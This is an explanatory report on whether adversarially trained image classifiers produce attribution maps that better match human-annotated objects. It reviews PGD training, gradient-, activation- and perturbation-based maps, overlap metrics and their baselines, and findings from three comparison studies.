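# Do adversarially robust image classifiers produce attribution maps that better match the objects people point to?

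## Adversarial training and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that assigns a label such as "dog" to a picture. An attribution map scores how important each pixel or region of the picture is to that output, and is usually viewed as a heat map laid over the image. Researchers developed adversarial training to defend classifiers against attacks, by training them so that small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture do not alter the label. They soon noticed that the maps of classifiers trained this way, called robust models, seemed to look more like the object in the picture than the maps of standard models, which are trained on unaltered pictures. The question is whether this impression holds when the maps are scored against boxes, outlines and clicks that people have made.

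Attribution maps built directly from a model's gradients mostly do match objects better when the model is adversarially robust, according to several measures. The largest comparison mostly finds no such gain for Grad-CAM, a coarser and very popular kind of map, or for maps made by hiding parts of the picture. Even a map that matches the object well doesn't establish what the model relies on, since some behavioural tests find that robust models rely more on backgrounds than standard ones do. Much of the evidence dates from before 2025, and it mixes two kinds of adversarial training that people often treat as one.

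### Adversarial examples and the training against them

*Robustness and Interpretability*, a 2018 set of slides by the MIT computer scientist Mądry, shows a photograph that a classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a faint pattern of noise, scaled by 0.005, leaves the picture looking the same to a person but makes the classifier label it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that random noise has to be very strong to fool most networks, but that for virtually any picture, a tiny change in some particular direction changes the label.

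Researchers count a change, written $\delta$, as tiny if its size is at most a number $\epsilon$. An l-infinity bound limits the largest change to any one pixel value, while an l2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, typical values of $\epsilon$ are 4/255 or 8/255 for l-infinity and 3.0 for l2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

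These bounds allow quite different changes to an image. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Under an l-infinity bound of 4/255, an attack may change every number by up to four brightness steps out of 255. Under an l2 bound of 3.0, it may change all of them by about two steps, or turn three black pixels white and leave the rest unchanged. A finding about one kind of training therefore may not apply to the other.

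The standard recipe comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$, a measure of error, small on average over pictures $x$ with labels $y$. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst permitted version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

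The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats a small step uphill on the loss. For the l-infinity bound the step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the sign function makes each step change every pixel value by $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then resets any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest permitted value. The l2 version usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and its projection shrinks the total change to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. After a few such steps, the training program updates the weights using the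 altered picture and the correct label.

PGD might miss a worse perturbation. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that a network trained against PGD will also withstand other attacks that use gradients.

Robustness is a matter of degree, and a model described as robust can still misclassify most attacked images. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues report that an ImageNet model made robust to l-infinity attacks correctly classified 59.05% of unaltered images and about 27% after a 20-step PGD attack of size 5/255.

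It also pays in ordinary accuracy. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained the same network, a ResNet-50, under many bounds and released the models. Five of their settings show the price:

| Training | Bound | Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 75.80% |
| l2 | 0.5 | 73.16% |
| l2 | 3.0 | 62.83% |
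| l-infinity | 4/255 | 63.86% |
| l-infinity | 8/255 | 54.53% |

Accuracy fell less in a network four times as wide, from 77.91% to 69.67% when it was adversarially trained with l2 perturbations of up to 3.0. Comparing the maps of a robust and a standard ResNet-50 therefore usually also means comparing a less accurate classifier with a more accurate one.

Part of this loss may be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a toy problem with two labels, in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others agree with it only very weakly. A standard classifier combines the weak features and gets above 99% accuracy. But an l-infinity attack can shift every weak feature slightly towards the wrong label, so that together they favour that label. The best defence is to ignore the weak features, which gives 95% accuracy.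 They prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Real photographs are much messier, but the example gives a reason to expect robust and standard models to use different features, and hence to have different attribution maps.

### Three families of attribution map

An attribution method takes a trained model, one image and one class, and returns a map of scores. Methods derive these scores from different sources, which matters because adversarial training affects some of those sources more directly than others.

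**Gradient-based maps** use the slope of the class score at each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, in which the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given picture a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ their saliency map takes the largest absolute derivative over the colour channels $k$:

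$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network produces the whole saliency map. Simonyan and colleagues expected the high-scoring pixels to fall on the object and used those pixels to draw bounding boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, so researchers have judged saliency maps by the object's position from the start.

A slope can miss what matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline picture $x'$, usually all black, to the actual picture $x$:

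$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + a(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,da$$

The scores then sum exactly to the difference between the model's output $F$ on the picture and on the baseline. In practice the method needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. However, the factor in front makes every black pixel score zero when the baseline is black, whatever the model does, and in general it lets some of the picture's own appearance pass straight into the map. In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on these methods, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) warn that the input can dominate such maps.

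**Activation-based maps** are computed from the late layers of a convolutional network. These layers produce small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern and shows roughly where it occurred. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM) for networks that average each final grid $A^k$ to a single number, then compute the score for class $c$ as the sum of these averages weighted by $w_k^c$. Taking the weighted sum before averaging gives a score for every position instead of one for the whole picture, so the map is $\sum_k w_k^c A^k$.

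CAM needs that particular architecture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by calculating the weights from gradients. With $y^c$ as the class score and $Z$ as the number of positions in the grid,

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is coarse: 14 by 14 cells for the VGG-16 network that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, which software then stretches to the size of the picture. Despite its name, Grad-CAM never uses the gradient at the pixels. It uses gradients at a late layer, and averages even those over all positions. A robust model could have much cleaner pixel gradients than a standard one and still produce much the same Grad-CAM map.

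**Perturbation-based maps** need no gradients at all. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced one such method in *RISE* (2018). It draws a large number of random masks, each made by switching off cells of a coarse grid, enlarging the grid to the size of the picture and shifting it a little. It multiplies the picture by each mask and records the model's output for the class. The score of pixel $i$, in the notation of the survey *Explaining by Removing* (2020), is

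$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x\odot M)\,M_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]}$$

or, leaving aside the soft edges of the masks, the average output over those masks that kept the pixel visible. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, cuts the picture into patches of similar colour, hides random subsets of them, and fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible. The coefficient of each patch is its score.

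Both methods treat the classifier as a black box and require many passes through it. They also feed it images unlike any in its training data, so an output may drop because the masked image is unusual, not because the hidden part was important. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this problem with tests that alter pixels, and it applies equally to maps made by altering pixels.

### The observation of 2018

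The claim about robust models began with the first of these families. In the same paper as the toy problem, Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and adversarially robust networks on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and a reduced ImageNet with a few broad animal classes. They displayed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The gradients of standard models looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained models seemed to them to "align well with perceptually relevant features (such as edges)" of the picture. They only scaled and clipped the gradients for display, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate techniques to get anything recognisable from a standard network.

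They also ran PGD on a robust model with a far larger $\epsilon$ than in training, and the altered picture often came to resemble the class that the model now assigned to it. On a standard model, the same procedure produced a noisy copy of the original. They reasoned that people ignore small changes to pixels, so a model trained to be insensitive to those changes will use features closer to the ones people use. Mądry's slides from the same year list the cleaner gradients under "(Unexpected?) Benefits" of robustness.

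Tsipras and colleagues based all of this on visual inspection. They did not compare any gradient with a box or an outline, gave no figure for how often the resemblance occurred, and called their experiments "only exploratory". A gradient that traces the edges of a dog and of the fence behind it may look far more meaningful than noise and still put much of its weight on the fence. The set-up also limits what the results show. The paper used both l-infinity and l2 training, but its bounds on the reduced ImageNet were 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and 1, respectively, well below the sizes now typical. The pictures also show the gradient of the loss, which mixes the slopes of all the class scores, while a saliency map uses the slope of one.

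Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same human-looking gradients in models made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. The effect is therefore not specific to PGD training. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) measured the perceptual similarity between a model's gradients and an estimate of the direction in which a picture becomes more typical of its dataset. On CIFAR-10, this similarity rose with robustness under three different training objectives, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then fell. This measurement is repeatable, unlike the visual judgment behind the original claim, but neither used human markings of where the object is.

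### Why the answer matters

People use attribution maps to check whether a model is right for the right reasons. Selvaraju and colleagues say such maps can help find a model's failure modes and help users decide how far to trust it, and they used their own maps to identify bias in a dataset. If adversarial training made maps more accurate guides to what a model uses, anyone who has to audit the model would have reason to accept some loss in the model's accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote in 2020 that much research already relied on the idea that robust models are easier for people to understand, but they treated the idea as still unconfirmed. Stephen Casper goes further in his sequence on interpretability, the study of how to understand what networks compute. He calls interpretability and the study of adversarial attacks inseparable, partly because robust networks tend to have clearer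 attribution maps and training networks to have clearer maps tends to make them more robust.

A clearer map can mislead, however, because a map can match what people consider relevant (plausibility) without matching what the model uses (faithfulness). Nielsen and colleagues compare saliency maps from a standard and a PGD-trained ResNet-50 and find the second set more visually appealing, but they caution against judging maps by eye, since an attractive map may do little to explain the prediction. A faithful map may also include more than the object. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients highlight both a cabbage butterfly and the leaf beneath it, and the leaf may really have contributed to the label. If it did, a map confined to the butterfly would match the box that a person draws but omit part of what the model used.

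## How overlap with human annotations is scored

An overlap score compares an attribution map with a region that a person has marked. Let $s_i$ be the map's value at pixel $i$, $N$ the number of pixels in the image, $B$ the marked region and $n$ the number of pixels in $B$. The common scores are all computed from these quantities, but they measure different kinds of match and can rank two maps differently.

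### The pointing game and box overlap

The simplest score looks at a single pixel. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies on an object of the right class, and a miss otherwise:

$$\mathrm{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The final figure is the average of this accuracy over the classes. Only the position of the peak matters, so the rest of the attribution can fall anywhere. The 2016 test also accepted a peak up to 15 pixels outside the region, because the maps from CAM were only 7 cells across on their shorter side and would have scored lower just for being coarse. This margin makes small objects much easier to hit, since a target of 30 by 30 pixels grows to 60 by 60, four times the area.

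A stricter test asks whether the map gives the object's position and size. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that two regions share divided by the number that lie in either:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels with values of at least $\tau$, and draws the tightest box around the largest connected patch of these pixels. The map counts as correct if this box and the human's box have an IoU of at least 0.5, and the score is the share of images with correct maps.

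The choice of threshold $\tau$ can determine which method scores better. Researchers had often fixed it at 0.2 for every method, which made methods that spread attribution more widely than CAM seem better at locating objects. When Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best threshold, the five newer methods they tested showed no major improvement over CAM. Comparing a robust model with a standard one at a fixed threshold could mislead in the same way, since the values in their maps may have quite different distributions. Choe and colleagues later suggested also averaging over IoU criteria of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, because 0.5 alone tests for only one degree of overlap.

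Since the evaluator draws a new box around the selected pixels, this score depends more on how far those pixels extend than on how much of the human's box they fill. If the human's box measures 40 by 50 pixels, a map that selects only the 176 pixels along its border gets a perfect IoU of 1, though it leaves 91% of the box empty. Robust models' gradients often look like edges, so their maps could do much better on this score than on one that counts pixels.

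In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) score localization as the IoU between the bounding box and all pixels with positive attribution. Setting the threshold at zero avoids tuning, but a pixel barely above zero counts as much as the highest one. If a random half of all pixels are positive and the box covers a share $b$ of the image, the score is $b/(1+b)$, or 0.33 for a box that fills half the image. The score also requires signed attributions, because nearly every pixel in a saliency map of absolute values would be positive and the score would be close to $b$.

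### Attribution mass and rank

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that IoU favours a map that fills the object's whole surface, when a classifier may well rely on only part of it. They proposed two scores without this requirement, relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy. The first is the share of the attribution that falls inside the region. Wang and colleagues use the same idea under the name "energy game", with negative values set to zero:

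$$\mathrm{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} \max(s_i, 0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(s_i, 0)}$$

A map confined to a dog's face gets a perfect mass score against a box around the whole dog. The mass score needs no threshold, but because it is calculated from sums, it depends heavily on the largest values in the map. For example, in an image of 10,000 pixels with a box of 2,000, a map that gives every pixel the value 1 has a mass score of 0.20. Raising ten pixels inside the box to 1,000 each increases the score to 0.60, although 99.9% of the map is unchanged and still carries no information about the object. If those ten pixels were outside the box, the score would fall to 0.10.

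This happens with real maps too. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, tried a mass score on a standard ResNet-50 and found that plain gradient maps beat every other method, because a few extreme pixels dominated the sum. They therefore preferred a rank score, which takes the $n$ highest pixels of the map, as many as the region contains, and counts how many of them lie inside it:

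$$\mathrm{Rank} = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_n \cap B|}{n}$$

By this score, the same gradient maps came last among the real methods on that network, with 0.259 compared with 0.465 for Grad-CAM. The score depends only on how the pixels rank by value, so ten pixels can shift it by at most 0.005 for a 2,000-pixel box, however large their values.

Newer work reports both scores. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) tests several attribution methods on 100 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects. For a vision transformer trained without labels, integrated gradients scored slightly higher than the paper's proposed contour method on rank (0.492 against 0.481) but far lower on mass (0.484 against 0.652). With so few images, the rank difference may be noise, but reporting only the mass score would have hidden that the two methods roughly tie on rank.

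### Precision, recall and F1

Precision and recall describe a selection $A$, usually the pixels above some threshold. Precision is the share of selected pixels that lie inside the region, recall is the share of the region that the selection covers, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

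In the image of 10,000 pixels with a box of 2,000, four selections give these results:

| Pixels selected | Inside the box | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 (whole image) | 2,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 at random | about 400 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The 500-pixel selection has by far the highest precision, but its F1 is lower than that of a map that selects everything. Even if all 500 pixels lay inside the box, F1 would reach only 0.40, because the selection would still miss three quarters of the box. A map can therefore get a low F1 because it selects few pixels, even when nearly all of them are inside the box.

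The first two rows could also come from the same map. If 400 of its 500 highest-valued pixels were inside the box, along with 600 of the next 1,500, lowering the threshold to include all 2,000 would raise F1 from 0.32 to 0.50. Where human outlines are available, Choe and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold by trying many and taking the area under the precision-recall curve.

Another option is to select exactly as many pixels as the region contains. Precision and recall then both have denominator $n$, so precision, recall and F1 all equal $|A \cap B|/n$, which is the rank score. In the first row, F1 and the rank score are both 0.50.

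F1 and IoU also carry the same information about any single image. Since $|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|$, dividing the top and bottom of the IoU by $|A|+|B|$ gives

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{F_1/2}{1 - F_1/2} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

For a single image, an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67. This conversion does not work for averages over many images, and the two averages can rank models differently. A model with F1 scores of 0 and 0.9 on two images has a lower mean F1 (0.45 against 0.50) but a higher mean IoU (0.41 against 0.33) than a model with an F1 of 0.5 on both.

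### Baselines and large objects

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline from a map that doesn't depend on the image. Random pixels fall inside the region in proportion to its size, so their expected rank score is $n/N$. Schulz and colleagues measured 0.167 for random maps, so the plain gradient's 0.259 is only 0.092 above the random baseline. A uniform map has a mass score of $b$, the region's share of the image. Selecting the whole image gives an IoU of $b$ and an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$.

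The baseline that has embarrassed most methods is a blob in the middle of the picture. Photographers tend to put their subject there. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives a formula for it, a Gaussian centred on an image of $M$ by $M$ pixels:

$$C_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(i-\frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2 + \left(j-\frac{M-1}{2}\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $M = 224$ and $\sigma = 56$. Any threshold turns this into a central disc, and the tightest box around a disc is a square. As the map never changes, neither does the square. Even so, Choe and colleagues found that it passed the 0.5 criterion on 52.5% of ImageNet test images, while CAM averaged 63.5% over three network architectures. Most of CAM's apparent success at locating objects is therefore available to a method that never looks at the picture.

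Choe and colleagues state that the width $\sigma$ does not affect the result, since the right threshold can produce a square of any size. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* agrees in principle, but points out that evaluators try only a fixed list of thresholds, so the width determines which squares they test. Scores are best checked against a baseline from the same study.

A simple baseline for the pointing game ignores the image's content and always points at the centre. It was correct 69.5% of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007 but only 27.7% on COCO, whose scenes are more crowded. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a published attribution method, scored 68.1% on VOC with one of the networks, slightly below this baseline.

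Large objects make all these baselines stronger. If a box covers 80% of the picture, selecting the whole image gives an F1 of 0.89, which leaves little room for a good map to stand out. Studies therefore drop such images, but their cutoffs differ. The 2016 pointing-game paper adds a difficult subset in which objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and another class is present. On VOC, the score for pointing at the centre falls to 42.6% in this subset. Schulz and colleagues keep boxes under 33%, and Wang and colleagues allow anything under 80%. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, the largest comparison of robust and standard models, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) remove images with more than one box or with a box covering over 50%. Scores from these studies are not comparable, and a result on small objects may not hold for large ones.

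The choice of images also matters because robust models make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. An older score, localization accuracy, counted an image as correct only if the label and the box were both right, so it would penalise a robust model for wrong labels as well as for poor boxes. Choe and colleagues instead score the map for the correct class, whatever the model predicted. Nourelahi and colleagues report results on 2,000 random images and on 2,000 images that both the robust and standard versions of a network label correctly.

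### Boxes, masks, clicks and gaze

Most of the evidence uses bounding boxes because they are quick to draw and ImageNet has many of them. But few objects are rectangular. If a lizard lies diagonally across its box and fills half of it, a map that selects exactly the lizard has perfect precision but a recall of 0.50, so its F1 is 0.67. If a map highlights the leaves in the corners of the box, those pixels count as correct. Wang and colleagues also found many ImageNet boxes that missed some of the relevant objects or were too big to isolate the relevant features.

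Segmentation masks outline the object pixel by pixel, so they exclude the background in the corners of a bounding box, but they are expensive to collect and many datasets have none. Choe and colleagues note that exact pixel precision and recall cannot be measured from boxes alone, so an F1 score against a box measures how well the map matches the box rather than the object.

Boxes and masks record where the object is, but not which parts of it a person needs to recognise it. A mask separates a zebra's body from the grass between its legs, but gives its stripes and hooves the same label. Clicks can come closer to identifying the parts people need if people are asked to mark what reveals the class, rather than just any point on the object. The result then depends on the wording of the task and on how many people take part.

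An eye tracker records where people look, so gaze data requires no deliberate judgment from them. Where they look can differ from what they find relevant, since people may look at a face or text unrelated to the label. They also tend to look towards the middle of a picture, so gaze data needs a centre baseline, just as boxes do.

Clicks and gaze points have no natural boundary. To compute F1, a researcher has to turn them into a region by choosing a radius or a cut-off, and this choice changes $n$ and therefore the score. Alternatively, the researcher can blur the points into a heat map and correlate it with the attribution map, which avoids the cut-off but still requires choosing the amount of blur.

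### Plausibility and faithfulness

All of these scores measure plausibility. They cannot establish faithfulness, because human annotations don't show what the model uses. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights the tracks in a picture of a locomotive. The map may be wrong, or the network may recognise trains by their tracks, in which case the map is faithful but still gets a low overlap score.

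Nourelahi and colleagues state the assumption behind scoring attribution maps by their overlap with human annotations, which is that the evidence a network uses lies on the annotated object. This is doubtful for photographs. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep.

Choe and colleagues show that the problem would remain even with perfect knowledge of the statistics. They treat each patch of an image as a cue $M$, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water, and score it by the true probability $p(Y \mid M)$ that an image containing this cue has the label $Y$, here "duck". Some threshold separates object from background only if

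$$\frac{p(Y \mid M_{\text{object}})}{p(Y \mid M_{\text{background}})} \ge 1$$

for essentially every pair of object and background cues. Water appears in many pictures of ducks, while the feet are often hidden. If water is the better clue, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. A map that reports the value of each cue exactly will then still fail to match the duck's outline.

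A robust model may get a higher overlap score than a standard model for several reasons. It may rely more on the object. It may rely on the same things as the standard model, but have a map that shows them more accurately. Or its map may differ in some other way that raises the score, such as being smoother, even though the model doesn't rely more on the object and the map isn't more accurate.

Controlling the images can bring plausibility and faithfulness closer together. Arras and colleagues used computer-rendered scenes of 3 to 10 simple shapes on a plain grey surface, with about 140,000 questions such as what colour a certain object is. The background carries no information and the question determines which objects matter, so a network that answers well probably relies on those objects. However, the network they tested answers questions about shapes and does not classify photographs,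 so this work is less directly relevant to image classifiers.

Researchers can also measure faithfulness separately, usually by altering the pixels that a map ranks highly and recording how far the prediction drops. Karimzadeh and colleagues did this on 100 ImageNet images. For the transformer trained without labels, a method that produces smooth masks placed 0.758 of its attribution inside the human's region, compared with 0.637 for integrated gradients, but had the lowest faithfulness score of the five methods, at −0.052. For a standard ResNet-50, the same method ranked first on both overlap and faithfulness. The faithfulness scores were all close to zero, between −0.052 and 0.091, so they are weak grounds for ranking the methods, but they don't support using overlap as a substitute for measuring faithfulness.

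There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness to use instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

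## Overlap measured against boxes and masks

Three studies published between 2021 and 2024 scored the attribution maps of robust and standard models against regions people had drawn. In each study, most maps built from pixel gradients overlapped the object better when the model was robust. The gain is moderate and is absent on one of the scores, and the studies' results for Grad-CAM conflict.

Wang and colleagues compared two publicly available ResNet-50 networks, one standard and one trained with l2 perturbations of up to 3.0, using eight kinds of gradient-based map. Nourelahi and colleagues tested nine attribution methods from all three families on five architectures, each in a standard and a PGD-trained version. In *Adversarial training and attribution methods enable evaluation of robustness and interpretability*, Santos, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) trained three smaller architectures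 themselves on STL-10, a collection of 96 by 96 pixel pictures in ten classes such as "truck" and "deer". They then drew masks by hand around the objects in 1,200 of the pictures.

| Study | Networks | Adversarial training | Pictures and regions | Overlap scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | l2, 3.0 | 1,500 from ImageNet, boxes under 80% of the picture | Mass, IoU of positive pixels, box localization |
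| Nourelahi and colleagues | AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161, MobileNet-v2 | PGD; the paper's attacks are l2, 3.0 | 2,000 from ImageNet per architecture, boxes up to 50% | Pointing game, box localization |
| Santos and colleagues | PreActResNet-18, ResNet-34, GoogLeNet | PGD, size 0.13, norm not named | 1,200 from STL-10, hand-drawn masks | Mean attribution on the object divided by mean attribution off it |

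Box localization is the share of pictures in which a box drawn around the map's selected pixels has an IoU above 0.5 with the box a person drew. All the networks are convolutional, so these results may not carry over to vision transformers.

### Gradient-based maps

Wang and colleagues report the clearest numbers for individual maps. The table shows mass, which is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box, and intersection over union (IoU), which is calculated between the box and all pixels with positive attribution.

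| Map | Mass, standard | Mass, robust (l2, 3.0) | IoU, standard | IoU, robust (l2, 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Boundary-based integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

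SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference picture. The last row is Wang and colleagues' method, which runs integrated gradients from a nearby picture with a different predicted label instead of from a black one.

Adversarial training improves the mass score of every map but the IoU of almost none. The scores can differ this way because IoU uses only the sign of each pixel's attribution, while the mass score also uses its magnitude.

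Suppose a box covers half of a picture and a random half of all pixels have positive attribution. The IoU is then 0.33. If the positive values are equally large inside and outside the box, the mass score is 0.50. If those inside are on average 1.5 times as large, the mass score rises to $1.5/(1.5+1) = 0.60$, but the IoU stays at 0.33 because no pixel has changed sign.

These figures are almost exactly the same as those for the plain gradient. Another measurement supports the explanation. Within the box, positive values made up 0.50 of the gradient's total absolute size in both models, so the signs there seem to be as evenly mixed in the robust model as in the standard one, and the models seem to differ in where the gradient is large. For integrated gradients, the positive share inside the box rose from 0.51 to 0.65 but the IoU stayed flat, most likely because the positive values grew larger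 rather than more numerous.

By the same arithmetic, if the signs are random, an average IoU of 0.33 implies that the boxes cover about half of the picture on average, so a map unrelated to the picture would have a mass score of about 0.50. The standard model's plain gradient, at 0.47, does no better than this baseline. The robust model's score of 0.60 is above chance, but 40% of its positive attribution still falls outside the box.

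None of the three studies reports an F1 score, but an IoU of 0.33 on a single picture corresponds to an F1 of 0.50. Selecting half the pixels at random would give the same F1 when the box covers half the picture. Selecting every positive pixel discards the information that adversarial training changes, so a reader who saw only this kind of score would wrongly conclude that the training does nothing for gradient maps.

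SmoothGrad, which averages gradients and needs no retraining, raises the standard model's mass score from 0.47 to 0.55, closing more than half of the gap to the robust model's 0.60. It raises the robust model's score only slightly, to 0.62.

A few very large values can dominate the mass score, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.60 might come from a small number of pixels. Box localization is a useful check because it depends on the extent of the selected area, not on how far its highest values exceed the rest. The 2022 conference version of Wang and colleagues' paper includes this score, with thresholds set at percentiles of the absolute attribution. All the maps did best near the 40th percentile, where about 60% of the pixels are selected. However, Wang and colleagues plot these results as curves and use them to compare kinds of map, not to compare the robust model with the standard one.

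Nourelahi and colleagues did make that comparison, using three gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of present and absent pixels. On pictures that both versions of a network labelled correctly, the robust versions scored significantly higher on both the pointing game and box localization (p < 0.003 in a Mann-Whitney test, which compares how two groups of scores rank). The same trend is visible in their example of a green lizard, where a ResNet-50's gradient maps were less noisy the more it had trained on attacked pictures.

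The paper's averages allow a rough estimate of this gain. Across eight of the nine methods and all five architectures, box localization averaged 47.4% for standard networks and 50.1% for robust ones, while the pointing game averaged 81.3% and 83.0%. If the five methods outside the gradient family had no net change, the three gradient-based methods gained an average of about 7 points on box localization and about 4 on the pointing game. Their gain would be larger if the other five got worse overall.

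Santos and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2024 with masks in place of boxes. For each picture they divided the mean attribution of the object's pixels by the mean attribution of the background's pixels. Unlike the mass score, this ratio has the same baseline for objects of every size, because a uniform map always gets 1. The two are closely related. If the region covers a share $b$ of the picture and $r$ is the ratio, and no attribution is negative, then

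$$\mathrm{Mass} = \frac{br}{br + 1 - b}$$

so a mass score of 0.60 for a region that fills half the picture corresponds to a ratio of 1.5.

PGD-trained networks had a higher ratio than standard ones when the maps came from the plain gradient, integrated gradients or gradient times input, but not when they came from guided backpropagation, which passes only positive contributions back through the network. Santos and colleagues take the absolute value of the plain gradient, whereas Wang and colleagues count only its positive part, so the gain does not depend on how the sign is handled.

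The PGD-trained networks also had higher ratios when they were more confident, and the increase was statistically significant for the same three gradient-based maps. Santos and colleagues had chosen the 1,200 pictures so that equal numbers had confidence below 0.5, between 0.5 and 0.9, and above 0.9.

The improvement may have come mainly from the background. In four of the pictures, examined more closely with integrated gradients, PGD training lowered the attribution of background pixels and changed that of the object's pixels less. Four pictures are too few to establish this, but it would fit the description of robust gradients as less noisy. If a standard map scatters attribution over the whole picture, removing the scatter improves the ratio even when the attribution on the object stays the same.

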